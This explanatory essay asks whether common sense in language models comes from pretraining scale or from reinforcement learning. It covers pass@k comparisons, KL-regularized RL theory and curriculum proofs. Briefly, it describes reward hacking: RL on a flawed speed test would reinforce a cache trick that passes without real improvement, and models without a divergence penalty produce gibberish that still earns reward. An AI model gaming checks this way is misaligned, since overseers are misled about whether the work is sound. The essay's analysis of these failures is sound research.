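# Does common sense in language models come from scale or from reinforcement learning, and what follows for automating engineering?

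## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it can operate a computer when other software acts on that text. Developers train these models in stages, and forecasters of AI progress disagree about which stage supplies common sense. In the first stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text. On one view, common sense grows with the size of this stage, and later training by trial and reward, called reinforcement learning, only brings out what is already there. Someone on a large engineering project has to decide what to do and in what order, and recognize when a result is wrong. If that takes common sense, and only the first stage supplies it, then the pace at which the first stage grows limits how soon AI could automate such projects.

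### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

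In this debate, scale means the size of pretraining, measured by parameters, text and computation. It excludes computation used in later training or in answering. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. Effort then moved to reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5, with large gains in hard mathematics and software work. For years scale was the obvious explanation of why models improved. Reinforcement learning is now a second candidate, and much of the present argument comes from that shift.

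Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a model that can already attempt a task. It scores the model's attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the attempts by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running a test suite. Together AI, a cloud computing company, trained the coding agent DeepSWE this way, rewarding it only when it submitted a fix that passed every test. In 200 training steps, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 23% to 42%.

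Repairing code against tests is an easy-to-verify task because the trainer can check the result easily and automatically, and so can the model while it works. Coding agents also depend on a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A better scaffold can raise a score without any change to the model, which makes it harder to trace an ability to a stage of training.

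### Common sense in an engineer's day

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability "to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in pursuit of ordinary practical goals. The definition emphasises the ability to use knowledge, which Brachman and Levesque argue AI research had neglected in favour of the knowledge itself. The Cyc project, for instance, spent decades writing down facts such as that people who die stay dead, and by 2019 it also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Brachman and Levesque regard such systems as fact calculators, because a person supplies the question and does something with the answer, and the system has no goals or history to determine when a fact matters.

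An invented example helps to separate common sense from related abilities. A team wants to speed up the search box of an online shop. Its test sends 100 queries and passes if the average reply takes under 200 milliseconds. After a colleague's change, the average drops to 11 milliseconds and the test passes. The engineer reviewing the change hesitates, because the shop's database has never returned a result that fast. She opens the test and finds that it sends the same query 100 times, whereas real customers type different things. The first reply takes 900 milliseconds, and a cache (a store of recent answers) returns the other 99 in 2 milliseconds each.

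Her factual knowledge includes what a cache does, but she could have passed an exam on caches and still approved the change. With formal reasoning, she can calculate that if one real query in five repeats an earlier one, the average will be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 900, or about 720 milliseconds, far over the limit. That calculation is mechanical once she has the premises, but nobody had given them to her. She got them through common sense, by being surprised at the right moment and connecting the surprise with the ordinary fact that shoppers look for different things. This is close to Brachman and Levesque's account of what common sense is for. Most of a working day is routine, but when something odd interrupts it, people use common sense to find a quick, plausible explanation or a next step. If that fails, they turn to slower analysis.

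She then has to use judgment to decide what to do about it. She could block the release, or let it through because it does no harm, and she has to decide how many different queries make a fair test. There is no rule for these decisions, and engineers often call the ability to make them well "taste". Prioritization is broader, because she has to weigh this problem against others. Fixing the test would take an afternoon, and the checkout page may be losing orders in the meantime.

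The example also shows why common sense is hard to teach with RLVR. If a developer used this speed test as the reward, training would reinforce the cache trick, because the trick passes and the reward gives no signal that the test is flawed. To reward a model for noticing that a test measures the wrong thing, someone must first build a second check that measures the right thing, which requires doing much of the noticing themselves.

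On the other hand, the definition leaves room for RL to contribute, which people tend to overlook when they describe common sense as "in the weights." Pretraining plainly teaches a model everyday facts, but it may not teach the model to use them at the right time. Brachman and Levesque, writing before ChatGPT, included among their open problems how a machine would learn to use the knowledge it had already learned. Practice with rewards is one possible answer.

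### Three claims, and who makes them

The view under discussion bundles together three claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

- The scale claim: common sense improves as pretraining grows.
- The elicitation claim: RL makes a model use common sense that it already has, and adds little outside the domains it trains on.
- The dependence claim: complex engineering, prioritization included, depends on common sense.

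Claims about scale, RL and engineering seldom appear together in print. The claim that common sense comes from scale is the oldest. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote in response to GPT-3 that large models trained on raw text could be plugged into other systems to provide an understanding of "the world, humans, natural language, and reasoning". The robotics company Generalist AI comes closest to the exact wording when it says the field learned from language models "that commonsense can emerge from scale". But it says this while arguing that physical common sense needs physical experience, so even in this account scale works only with the right data. Neither passage discusses RL or engineering projects.

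Critics have described the claim about as clearly as its supporters. *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the start of 2025 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, lists among the failed approaches the hypothesis that common sense might "emerge" in models trained on vast quantities of data. Yet Marcus and Davis accept the dependence claim, and predicted that AI agents would not work well until AI made major progress on common sense. So sceptics and believers can agree that engineering needs common sense and still disagree on whether scale will provide it.

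The statement closest to the elicitation claim is about taste. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt finds that AI systems have quite bad taste and judgment in many domains, and that these improve substantially more slowly than general ability to act as an agent. By taste and judgment he means having good instincts and making good calls when the right choice isn't straightforward. He offers "one story" for the slow progress, which is that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from RL on the domain in question, and currently doesn't transfer well between domains. On that account, most improvement outside the domains that get heavy RL has to come from pretraining, which he guesses advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He also thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026, in which case this weakness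 could shrink quickly.

The "or" in that story means that RL on a domain can also produce taste in that domain, which is a much weaker claim than that taste comes only from pretraining. A related version, which circulates in online debates about AI timelines, concerns general smartness. In this version, RLVR makes a model strong on the topics its training tasks cover, but on anything sufficiently different the model stays at the level it reached in pretraining, and more scale raises that level. Taste and smartness both overlap with common sense but are not the same as it, so using evidence about one of the three as evidence about another requires an argument.

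### What "already there" can mean

Elicitation means making a model reliably use an ability it already has, rather than giving it a new one. Researchers mean at least three different things when they say a model already has an ability, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

Sometimes they mean that the base model shows the ability now and then. Ask it a thousand times to review the shop's speed test, and in one reply it points out the repeated query. The standard measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

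pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so an ability that turns up once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of about 63%.

RL can turn such a rarity into a habit. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from a common form of RL that rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting away from its base. The best trade-off between the two has a simple form:

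q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would then succeed 96% of the time. On a benchmark this looks like a new skill, but training has only reweighted replies the base model could already give. If the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the formula gives a success rate of about one in 45,000 after training. In practice, training would probably never get going, because no attempt would succeed and earn the reward.

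A language model assigns some probability to almost any string of text, so "possible for the base model" rules out almost nothing. Li and Liu therefore use "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Making those behaviours more reliable counts as elicitation, and adding new ones to the set counts as creation. The definition is sensible, but it makes whether RL "created" an ability depend partly on how many samples someone could practically draw from the base model.

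*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separately measures whether a base model can produce complete solutions and whether it can carry out each component skill when someone else does the combining. In synthetic tasks with three small language models, some checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) executed every component reliably but still failed to improve under RL, because sampling never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest amount of training on worked combinations fixed this, and RL then produced substantial gains. Similarly, a base model might know the facts about caches and shoppers and be able to do the arithmetic needed to catch the faulty speed test, but never put them together. Because common sense is the effective use of knowledge, having these components is not enough for a model to have common sense.

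The second meaning is that little has to be added to the model to bring the ability out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use a model's weights, and the amount by which this shortens it is the information that the model contains about the task. They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. But a model that had only been pretrained typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach its best score. Post-training, the general name for everything after pretraining, cut that by several orders of magnitude.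 So pretraining made the performance possible, and post-training reduced how much had to be added to reach it. The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the compute used to find it, so an RL run that used a great deal of compute could still count as a small change.

The third meaning concerns what happens inside the network. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, where a model drops a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. It derives a pattern of internal activity from a base model and adds that pattern to a version of the model further trained for reasoning. This reliably made the trained model backtrack, but adding the same pattern to the base model did not. The pattern therefore existed before the reasoning training, but only the trained model responded to it by backtracking. *Base Models Know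 How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) leans further towards elicitation. It sorts reasoning into categories, steers base models along them with the same kind of intervention, and concludes that training mainly teaches when to use each mechanism. That still gives training a large role in common sense, because knowing when to use a mechanism is a good part of what the term means.

People easily confuse these meanings. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small set of examples was enough to bring out step-by-step reasoning, and infers that no amount of post-training can elicit an ability the model did not pick up in pretraining. If "elicit" has its usual meaning, the statement is true by definition. If it means that RL can never build a new ability, the experiment does not show this, because bringing out one ability with a little training does not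 rule out building another with more.

### Observations that would help decide

The best evidence on the scale claim would come from testing base models that differ only in size on everyday situations nobody has written about. The situations must be new because larger models also memorise more riddles. The claim would gain support if the larger models did better and weaken if they did not. Ideally, each model would also be tested with and without the same RL, since a small model with RL that beat a much larger base model would show that scale is not the only route to common sense.

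Individual blunders are weak evidence about the scale claim. Marcus and Davis report that an OpenAI model from late 2024 put the Earth in view of an astronaut on the far side of the Moon. They also concede that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes they had found in GPT-3, but add that new examples kept appearing. A steady supply of blunders shows that common sense is still imperfect, but not whether blunders are becoming rarer, which is what the scale claim is about.

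The elicitation claim has two parts, and one can be true without the other. The first is that RL gives a model nothing new within the domain it trains on, and pass@k comparisons give mixed evidence on this. The second is that RL does not improve performance on tasks unlike those in training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports results that count against the first part but support the second. RL on mathematics widened the range of grade-school problems that a model could solve, but left its performance on six general benchmarks outside mathematics essentially unchanged. In *SWE-RL*, however, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) applied RL to software data alone and saw improvement on five tasks outside that domain, which counts against the second part.

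Either result bears on common sense only to the extent that those benchmarks measure it. The same concern applies to most of the controlled evidence, which is about mathematics, code or chess. A more direct test would apply RL only to mathematics and code and then ask the model to review, say, a hospital's target for waiting times. If it noticed a misleading measure that its base model missed even over thousands of attempts, that would be strong evidence against the elicitation claim.

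Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expect results of that kind. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, they agree that RL tends to produce models that are good at their training tasks but generalise poorly. They attribute this to poor training environments, and predict that richer and more varied ones will produce general ability as an agent, much as more varied text did for pretraining. Their company, Mechanize, sells work on such environments, so they have an interest in the answer, but the prediction is testable. It also exposes a weakness in the elicitation claim, because if developers apply RL to enough domains, very little of an engineer's work may remain "outside the domains it trains on".

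The dependence claim is the hardest to test, because an unfinished project does not show what the agent lacked. Marcus and Davis cite an apparently clear case from a benchmark of simulated office work. An agent told to write its responses to a file called answer.docx wrote plain text into the file, which ruined the result. The benchmark's creators attributed this to a lack of common sense and background knowledge. Failures on large projects have other possible explanations. ezyang (2026), a blogger on software, argues that agents lack context specific to each project, some of which they could get only by talking to people. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* points to training, which probably includes many more short tasks than long ones because short ones cost less to make and run. Unreliability alone would also cause failures. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time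 and cannot repair its errors finishes a 50-step job 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time, even if its common sense has not improved.

A test of dependence would therefore give two agents the same project notes, the same tools and equal coding skill, and check whether the one with more common sense finishes more of the complex projects. If an agent is given everything a human colleague has read and still polishes the search box while the checkout page fails, missing context doesn't explain the mistake. Success without common sense would count against the dependence claim, and Greenblatt's agents are a partial example. They had poor priorities but got through months' worth of easy-to-verify work, where they could keep running tests and correcting themselves. Erdil and colleagues point out that no such check exists for whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether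 it gives a customer with a vague request what they wanted, so the claim may hold for that part of engineering and fail for the rest.

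## Theoretical arguments about what prediction and reward can teach

### Why predicting text might teach everyday facts

One argument holds that a base model could pick up some common sense without being taught it directly, because it is trained to predict text. The training loss on each token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to that token. A token given a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the loss, and one given a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10. For example, grammar alone allows hundreds of next words after "She left the ice cream on the dashboard for two hours, and when she came back it had". A model that puts most of its probability on "melted" has a much lower loss than one that spreads it evenly. To do as well with butter, candles and crayons, the model needs something that works like the knowledge that parked cars get hot and that heat melts some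 things.

Writers seldom state commonsense facts, because their readers already know them. But these facts affect what writers put next, so knowing them lowers a model's prediction loss on a vast number of passages that nobody wrote to teach them. Memorizing the text instead isn't practical. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that GPT-4 has roughly 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that its training text has about 10¹³ tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token takes about 16 bits, so the raw text takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, about five times what the parameters can hold. The model therefore has to compress the text, and a regularity that holds across a million stories takes far less room to store than the stories do.

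Shallow regularities also compress text, which weakens the argument. "Ice cream" and "melted" often occur close together, and as long as that association predicts equally well, training to reduce the loss doesn't favor a rule about heat. Varied text helps because one rule can replace many separate associations. Size helps with rarer regularities. For example, a database that suddenly answers in 11 milliseconds has probably skipped some work, but knowing this lowers the loss on very few tokens, so a model may need a lot of text and parameters to learn it. This is a reasonable theoretical case for the scale claim, but it supports variety as much as size. It also concerns only what a model knows when it predicts text, and common sense requires using that knowledge for a goal.

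### How many bits a reward carries

Ord's main argument compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, every token provides a signal of at most 16 bits. This maximum falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can largely predict the next token from the preceding text. Dividing GPT-4's capacity by its number of training tokens also gives 3 bits per token, a match that surprised Ord.

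In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model writes a whole attempt and then gets one verdict. If it passes with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred attempts and about 0.01 when it passes once in a thousand. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one, so its training got less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For engineering tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt runs to a million tokens. He puts the overall loss of information per hour of training at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and it gets worse as tasks get longer.

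Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn far less from either kind of training. A trainer can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Given how well RL has worked, Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn from RL, not the depth. DeepMind's RL agents became superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child, and training an agent on one Atari game usually impeded its learning of another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind. If Ord is right, this matters a great deal for common sense, which has to work in situations nobody prepared for. But the bit count doesn't establish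 that he is, because H(p) measures only how much a model can learn from a verdict, not whether what it learns applies to one kind of task or to many.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author initially agreed with Ord, points out that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, in which pretraining would achieve basically nothing. It argues that RL provides few bits but all of them are about succeeding at the task, while most of pretraining's bits are about incidental wording. A comparison with ordinary next-token prediction supports this. Training a model that way on its own successful attempts works worse than RL, even though it uses much the same text and gives a signal on every token.

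The post describes itself as speculative and accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that RL can only make changes that are a few bits away from what the base model already does, so RL could not teach language from scratch, and that RL improves the rewarded task while doing little for others. It also argues that pretraining doesn't generalize far either, and only seems to because next-token prediction covers so many tasks. The two sides therefore disagree about how efficient RL is, but agree that it mainly improves the tasks it rewards. Whether RL can teach common sense then depends largely on whether anyone can write a reward for it.

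### The exploration problem

The formula that Li and Liu use for elicitation also shows how much depends on the base model. It comes from maximizing

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities π have moved from the base model's probabilities π₀. The best possible result is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) is the probability of reply y after ideal training, r(y) is its reward, and β again sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another must gain nothing, so r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every reply. Solving for π* gives the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized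 RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

The table extends the earlier example to more starting probabilities and a weaker penalty. A correct reply still gets a reward of 1, and any other reply gets 0. The table also gives the average number of attempts before the base model first succeeds.

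| Base probability of a correct reply | After ideal training, β = 0.1 | After ideal training, β = 0.05 | Average attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.96 | over 0.99999 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 0.998 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00002 | 0.33 | 1 billion |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

A reply with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies the base model's probabilities. Halving β, however, raises the one-in-a-billion reply's probability after training from negligible to one in three, so in theory a developer could make almost any other reply likely by relaxing the penalty. But the penalty also protects what the model learned in pretraining. With β = 0, the objective doesn't refer to the base model at all, which, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, can lead to catastrophic forgetting.

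The last column shows the more serious obstacle, known as the exploration problem. The formula describes where ideal training ends, but real training has to get there by sampling, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that a model can only improve on attempts it has already sampled. At one success in a billion and 10,000 tokens per attempt, a single reward on one problem takes about 10¹³ tokens, which is Ord's estimate for all of GPT-4's pretraining. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because the number of possible attempts grows exponentially. Success rates of exactly zero hardly ever occur, so the limit in practice is how long a developer can wait for a reward.

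*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the severity of this limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. It also concludes that long training can shift from exploiting common solutions to raising the probability of rare ones.

### Rewards on easier subtasks

A good reply to the exploration problem is that a trainer can reward parts of a solution instead of waiting for the whole solution to turn up by chance. If a base model gets each ten-step block of a 300-step calculation right half the time, it gets all thirty blocks right with probability 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. But a trainer who rewards single blocks sees a success in half the attempts. Once RL has made each block 99.9% reliable, the model completes the whole calculation correctly with probability 0.999³⁰, or about 97%.

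Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove a general version of this. Their task is to track a state through T steps, where an unknown rule determines each state from the previous state and the next input. The base model is competent only on blocks of B steps, with B much smaller than T. Their algorithm splits long problems into short ones, uses a checker to train on those, and joins the results. Leaving aside logarithms and a factor for how complex the rule is, the part of the checking cost that depends on the base model grows as

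(T/B) · C_ans(B) + C_seq(B)

where C_ans(B) is about one over the base model's chance of getting a block's final state right, and C_seq(B) is about one over its chance of getting every step in the block right. Standard RL on the full problem has to pay C_seq(T) instead, which can be exponentially larger. In this setting, then, RL can make a model reliable at something its base would practically never do.

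The proof assumes that the state at each step contains everything that matters, that the same rule applies throughout, and that the checker can judge the state after any number of steps. Many calculations meet these conditions. An engineering project mostly doesn't, because the right next step depends on the project's whole history, and there may be no checker for a half-finished judgment such as "this test looks suspicious". *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) obtains exponential savings under a different condition, that each of K stages needs only about the K-th root of the samples that direct training would need. For example, three stages of a thousand samples each could replace direct training on a billion, but for common sense the difficulty is finding such stages.

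When reward comes only at the end, how quickly RL learns a chain of steps depends on whether each correct step raises the chance of final success. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) measure this by dividing the probability of success if the model takes a given step by the probability if it doesn't. If this ratio stays clearly above 1 for every correct step and below 1 for every wrong one, the number of iterations RL needs to find the right chain grows only with the square of the chain's length. If a correct step helps only when all the others are correct too, the number of iterations can grow exponentially.

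They also show how RL can get stuck when the base model is weak. In their smallest example, the model makes two choices, each A or B. Choosing A twice always passes the check, choosing B twice passes half the time, and mixing them always fails. If the base model picks A with probability p, then starting with A succeeds with probability p and starting with B succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. When p is below one third, starting with B succeeds more often, so training reinforces B and the model settles permanently at a 50% pass rate. This happens even though the model could represent the perfect answer from the start and sometimes produced it. This may be the more realistic danger for judgment, since a shortcut that often passes can replace a sounder habit that the base model shows only occasionally.

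Whether RL deserves credit for what a curriculum achieves is partly a question of definition. Li and Liu accept that RL can help create abilities, but they credit the whole system, in which search, interaction or new information exposes attempts that ordinary sampling would miss. The distinction matters little for forecasting, because if developers can build such systems for judgment, judgment can improve without more pretraining.

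### Two proofs about combining the stages

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that training a model on prediction and then on reward can teach it something that prediction alone practically cannot. The task, called parity, is to find the product of d numbers, each +1 or −1. A network is believed to need exponentially many examples to learn to give the product in one step. The task becomes easy if the network multiplies one number at a time and writes down each intermediate result. In the training data, a share p of the examples include these intermediate results, and the rest give only the answer.

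After pretraining, the model has the same mixture of behaviors. With probability p it writes out the working and gets the correct answer. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. If it always picks the most likely next token, it does no better than chance when p is below one third. This is because worked examples always begin by copying the first number, and a bare answer equals that number half the time. After writing the first number, the model continues with the working only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which requires p to be above one third. Below that, it stops and gives the first number as its answer.

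RL then discards wrong attempts. It keeps every attempt that works the problem out and about half of the guesses, so each round doubles the odds that the model works the problem out. Starting from p = 0.1, the share of attempts that work it out rises to 0.18, 0.31 and 0.47, crossing the threshold in the third round. Starting from p = 0.001, crossing it takes nine rounds. In experiments with 50 numbers and p = 0.25, a small transformer was still guessing after more than ten million pretraining examples, but it reached 100% accuracy after brief RL training.

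The theorems cover a simplified model made of linear predictors. They assume that the pretraining data already contain correct demonstrations that are not exponentially rare, that the reward depends on whether the whole chain of working is correct, and that pretraining and RL use the same task. Within those limits, the result complicates the elicitation claim. RL only amplified a behavior that the base model already had, but this raised accuracy from guessing to perfect, and more pretraining of the same kind could not practically have replaced it. If the internet contains rare but good examples of engineers questioning a suspicious result, RL might amplify that behavior in the same way, provided that the reward depends on whether the questioning was right.

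*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026), the other paper, from the ICML conference, examines what pretraining data RL needs to work afterwards. A simple transformer receives pairs of inputs and outputs and has to infer the linear rule that connects them. Pretraining covers some directions in the input space well and others poorly, and the final test puts weight on the poorly covered ones. In post-training, the model refines its answer over k steps. Supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) corrects every step, while the paper's stand-in for RL corrects only the last.

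Their theorems concern fine-tuning. Among the solutions that fit the examples perfectly, the one closest to the pretrained model changes it only in the directions that the examples cover, and gradient descent reaches that solution. The conclusion about RL comes from an analysis of how sharply the loss curves. It turns on a number ρ, which is small if pretraining covered the new directions and large if it did not. Above 1, errors grow with each refinement step, and the largest safe training step shrinks roughly as

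1 / (k² · ρ^(2k−2))

With ten refinement steps, raising ρ from 1 to 2 makes the safe step about 260,000 times smaller. So training on final outcomes works best on tasks the model has partly learned in pretraining, and it needs a lot of data that is not too hard. In experiments with a 9.5-million-parameter transformer, more data did help.

This seems to support the view that pretraining sets the limits, but the result depends on how evenly the pretraining data cover the possible inputs, not on model size. Outcome training also has trouble with new tasks even though the stand-in for RL is easier to learn from than real RL. The stand-in has no sampling, so there is no exploration problem, and its loss measures how far the final answer was from the truth, which is a much richer signal than pass or fail.

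### The case for starting with reward

The arguments above assume that pretraining on text is the foundation. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that it is the wrong foundation for general reasoning. Most text records the results of thinking but not the steps that led to them. A model trained on "5+3=8; 2+1=3" can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign tends to follow a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. They suspect that learning such patterns leaves the model in a local minimum, where small changes cannot improve it even though better solutions exist, and that later RL cannot easily get it out.

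Their main test uses two obscure programming languages. Models got the full rules and some examples, and had to write programs that are trivial in Python. They averaged about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, the only model with extensive RL for reasoning, printed two-letter words in the harder language 64–71% of the time, while no other model exceeded 13%. But in the other language it did no better than GPT-4o, and no model could reliably write a program for Fibonacci numbers. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of current ability, but o1's lead in the harder language suggests that RL can help a model apply what it knows in unfamiliar settings.

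Han and colleagues also trained agents to play Go on a small board. An agent trained only with RL won 66% of its games against one that first imitated experts and then trained with RL and a penalty of 0.1 for diverging from what it had learned by imitation. When the penalty was 0.5, the RL-only agent won 92%. As the formula for π* implies, a larger penalty keeps the agent closer to its imitation of the experts. Han and colleagues concede that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, both agents could end up equally good. They add that removing the penalty is generally not feasible for language models, because without it they start to produce gibberish that still earns a high reward.

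Go has a small set of moves and rules that determine the winner exactly. Language has far more options at each step. A model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with RL on artificial puzzles that use few symbols, then transferring the resulting reasoning skill to language. Whether the skill would transfer is unknown, and Ord's example of a champion Go program that could not play tic-tac-toe gives some reason to doubt it.

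The proposal suits mathematics better than common sense, because it depends on separating reasoning from knowledge, and common sense is the use of knowledge. Han and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the sentence "The coffee was unbearably hot, so he poured it into a ...". Most people would choose a porcelain cup over a metal one, and it is unclear whether they remember this or work it out. The objection doesn't undermine their criticism of next-token prediction, but that criticism assumes that text leaves out the reasoning steps, which Tsilivis and colleagues partly reject. If those steps are rare in the training data but not absent, pretraining may still help, and RL can find them.

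### What only experiments can settle

In theory, the limits of RL depend on quantities that nobody can derive. One is how often base models already show common sense. A base model might raise an engineer's doubt about a suspicious test once in a hundred replies or once in a billion, and the table gives opposite forecasts for the two cases. Another is transfer, the effect of training on one task on performance in others. The formula for π* treats every prompt separately, but in a real model all replies depend on the same parameters, so training on code also changes how the model would review a hospital's waiting-time target. None of these analyses predicts whether that change is an improvement.

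The theory of subtasks also leaves open whether real models combine skills they learn separately, and the first experiments disagree. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on separate skills did not reliably carry over to tasks that combine them. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), RL that rewarded only the outcome did not increase the depth of combination at all. But *Explorer-Zero* (2026) found that subtask rewards helped most on the most complex tasks, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a suitable curriculum raised the limit of what the base model could solve.

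## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

How much RL can add depends on how often the base model already succeeds, which researchers can measure wherever a program can check the answers. They let a base model and its RL-trained version attempt the same problems many times, then compare how many each solves. Nearly all of these comparisons use mathematics or code.

### How more attempts can reverse a ranking

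A model's pass@k score on a benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Suppose a base model has p = 0.01 on every problem. After RL, p rises to 0.6 on 80% of the problems and falls to 0 on the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 48% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 80% |
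| 256 | 92% | 80% |

On a single attempt, the RL version looks 48 times better than the base model, but the base model catches up at about 160 attempts and is well ahead at 256. Many researchers interpret a crossing like this as elicitation, meaning that RL brings out abilities the base model already had. The base model could already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, so RL seems only to have made some solutions more frequent while losing others. If RL had taught the model to solve many new problems, the RL version should have stayed ahead even with many attempts.

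This inference has gaps. The average could hide a few newly solvable problems among a larger number of problems the model can no longer solve, so it helps to compare the models problem by problem. More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the answer.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, along with RL versions that other groups had released. They used six benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per problem on most and up to 1,024 on small sets such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students.

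The RL versions did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two RL models known for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME and still lost their lead. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with images. In those tests, however, the starting models had already had other post-training, so the results don't compare RL with a true base model.

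The problem-by-problem results mostly support the elicitation reading. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Longer training also narrowed the range of solvable problems. After 450 steps of RL, pass@1 on the training problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%.

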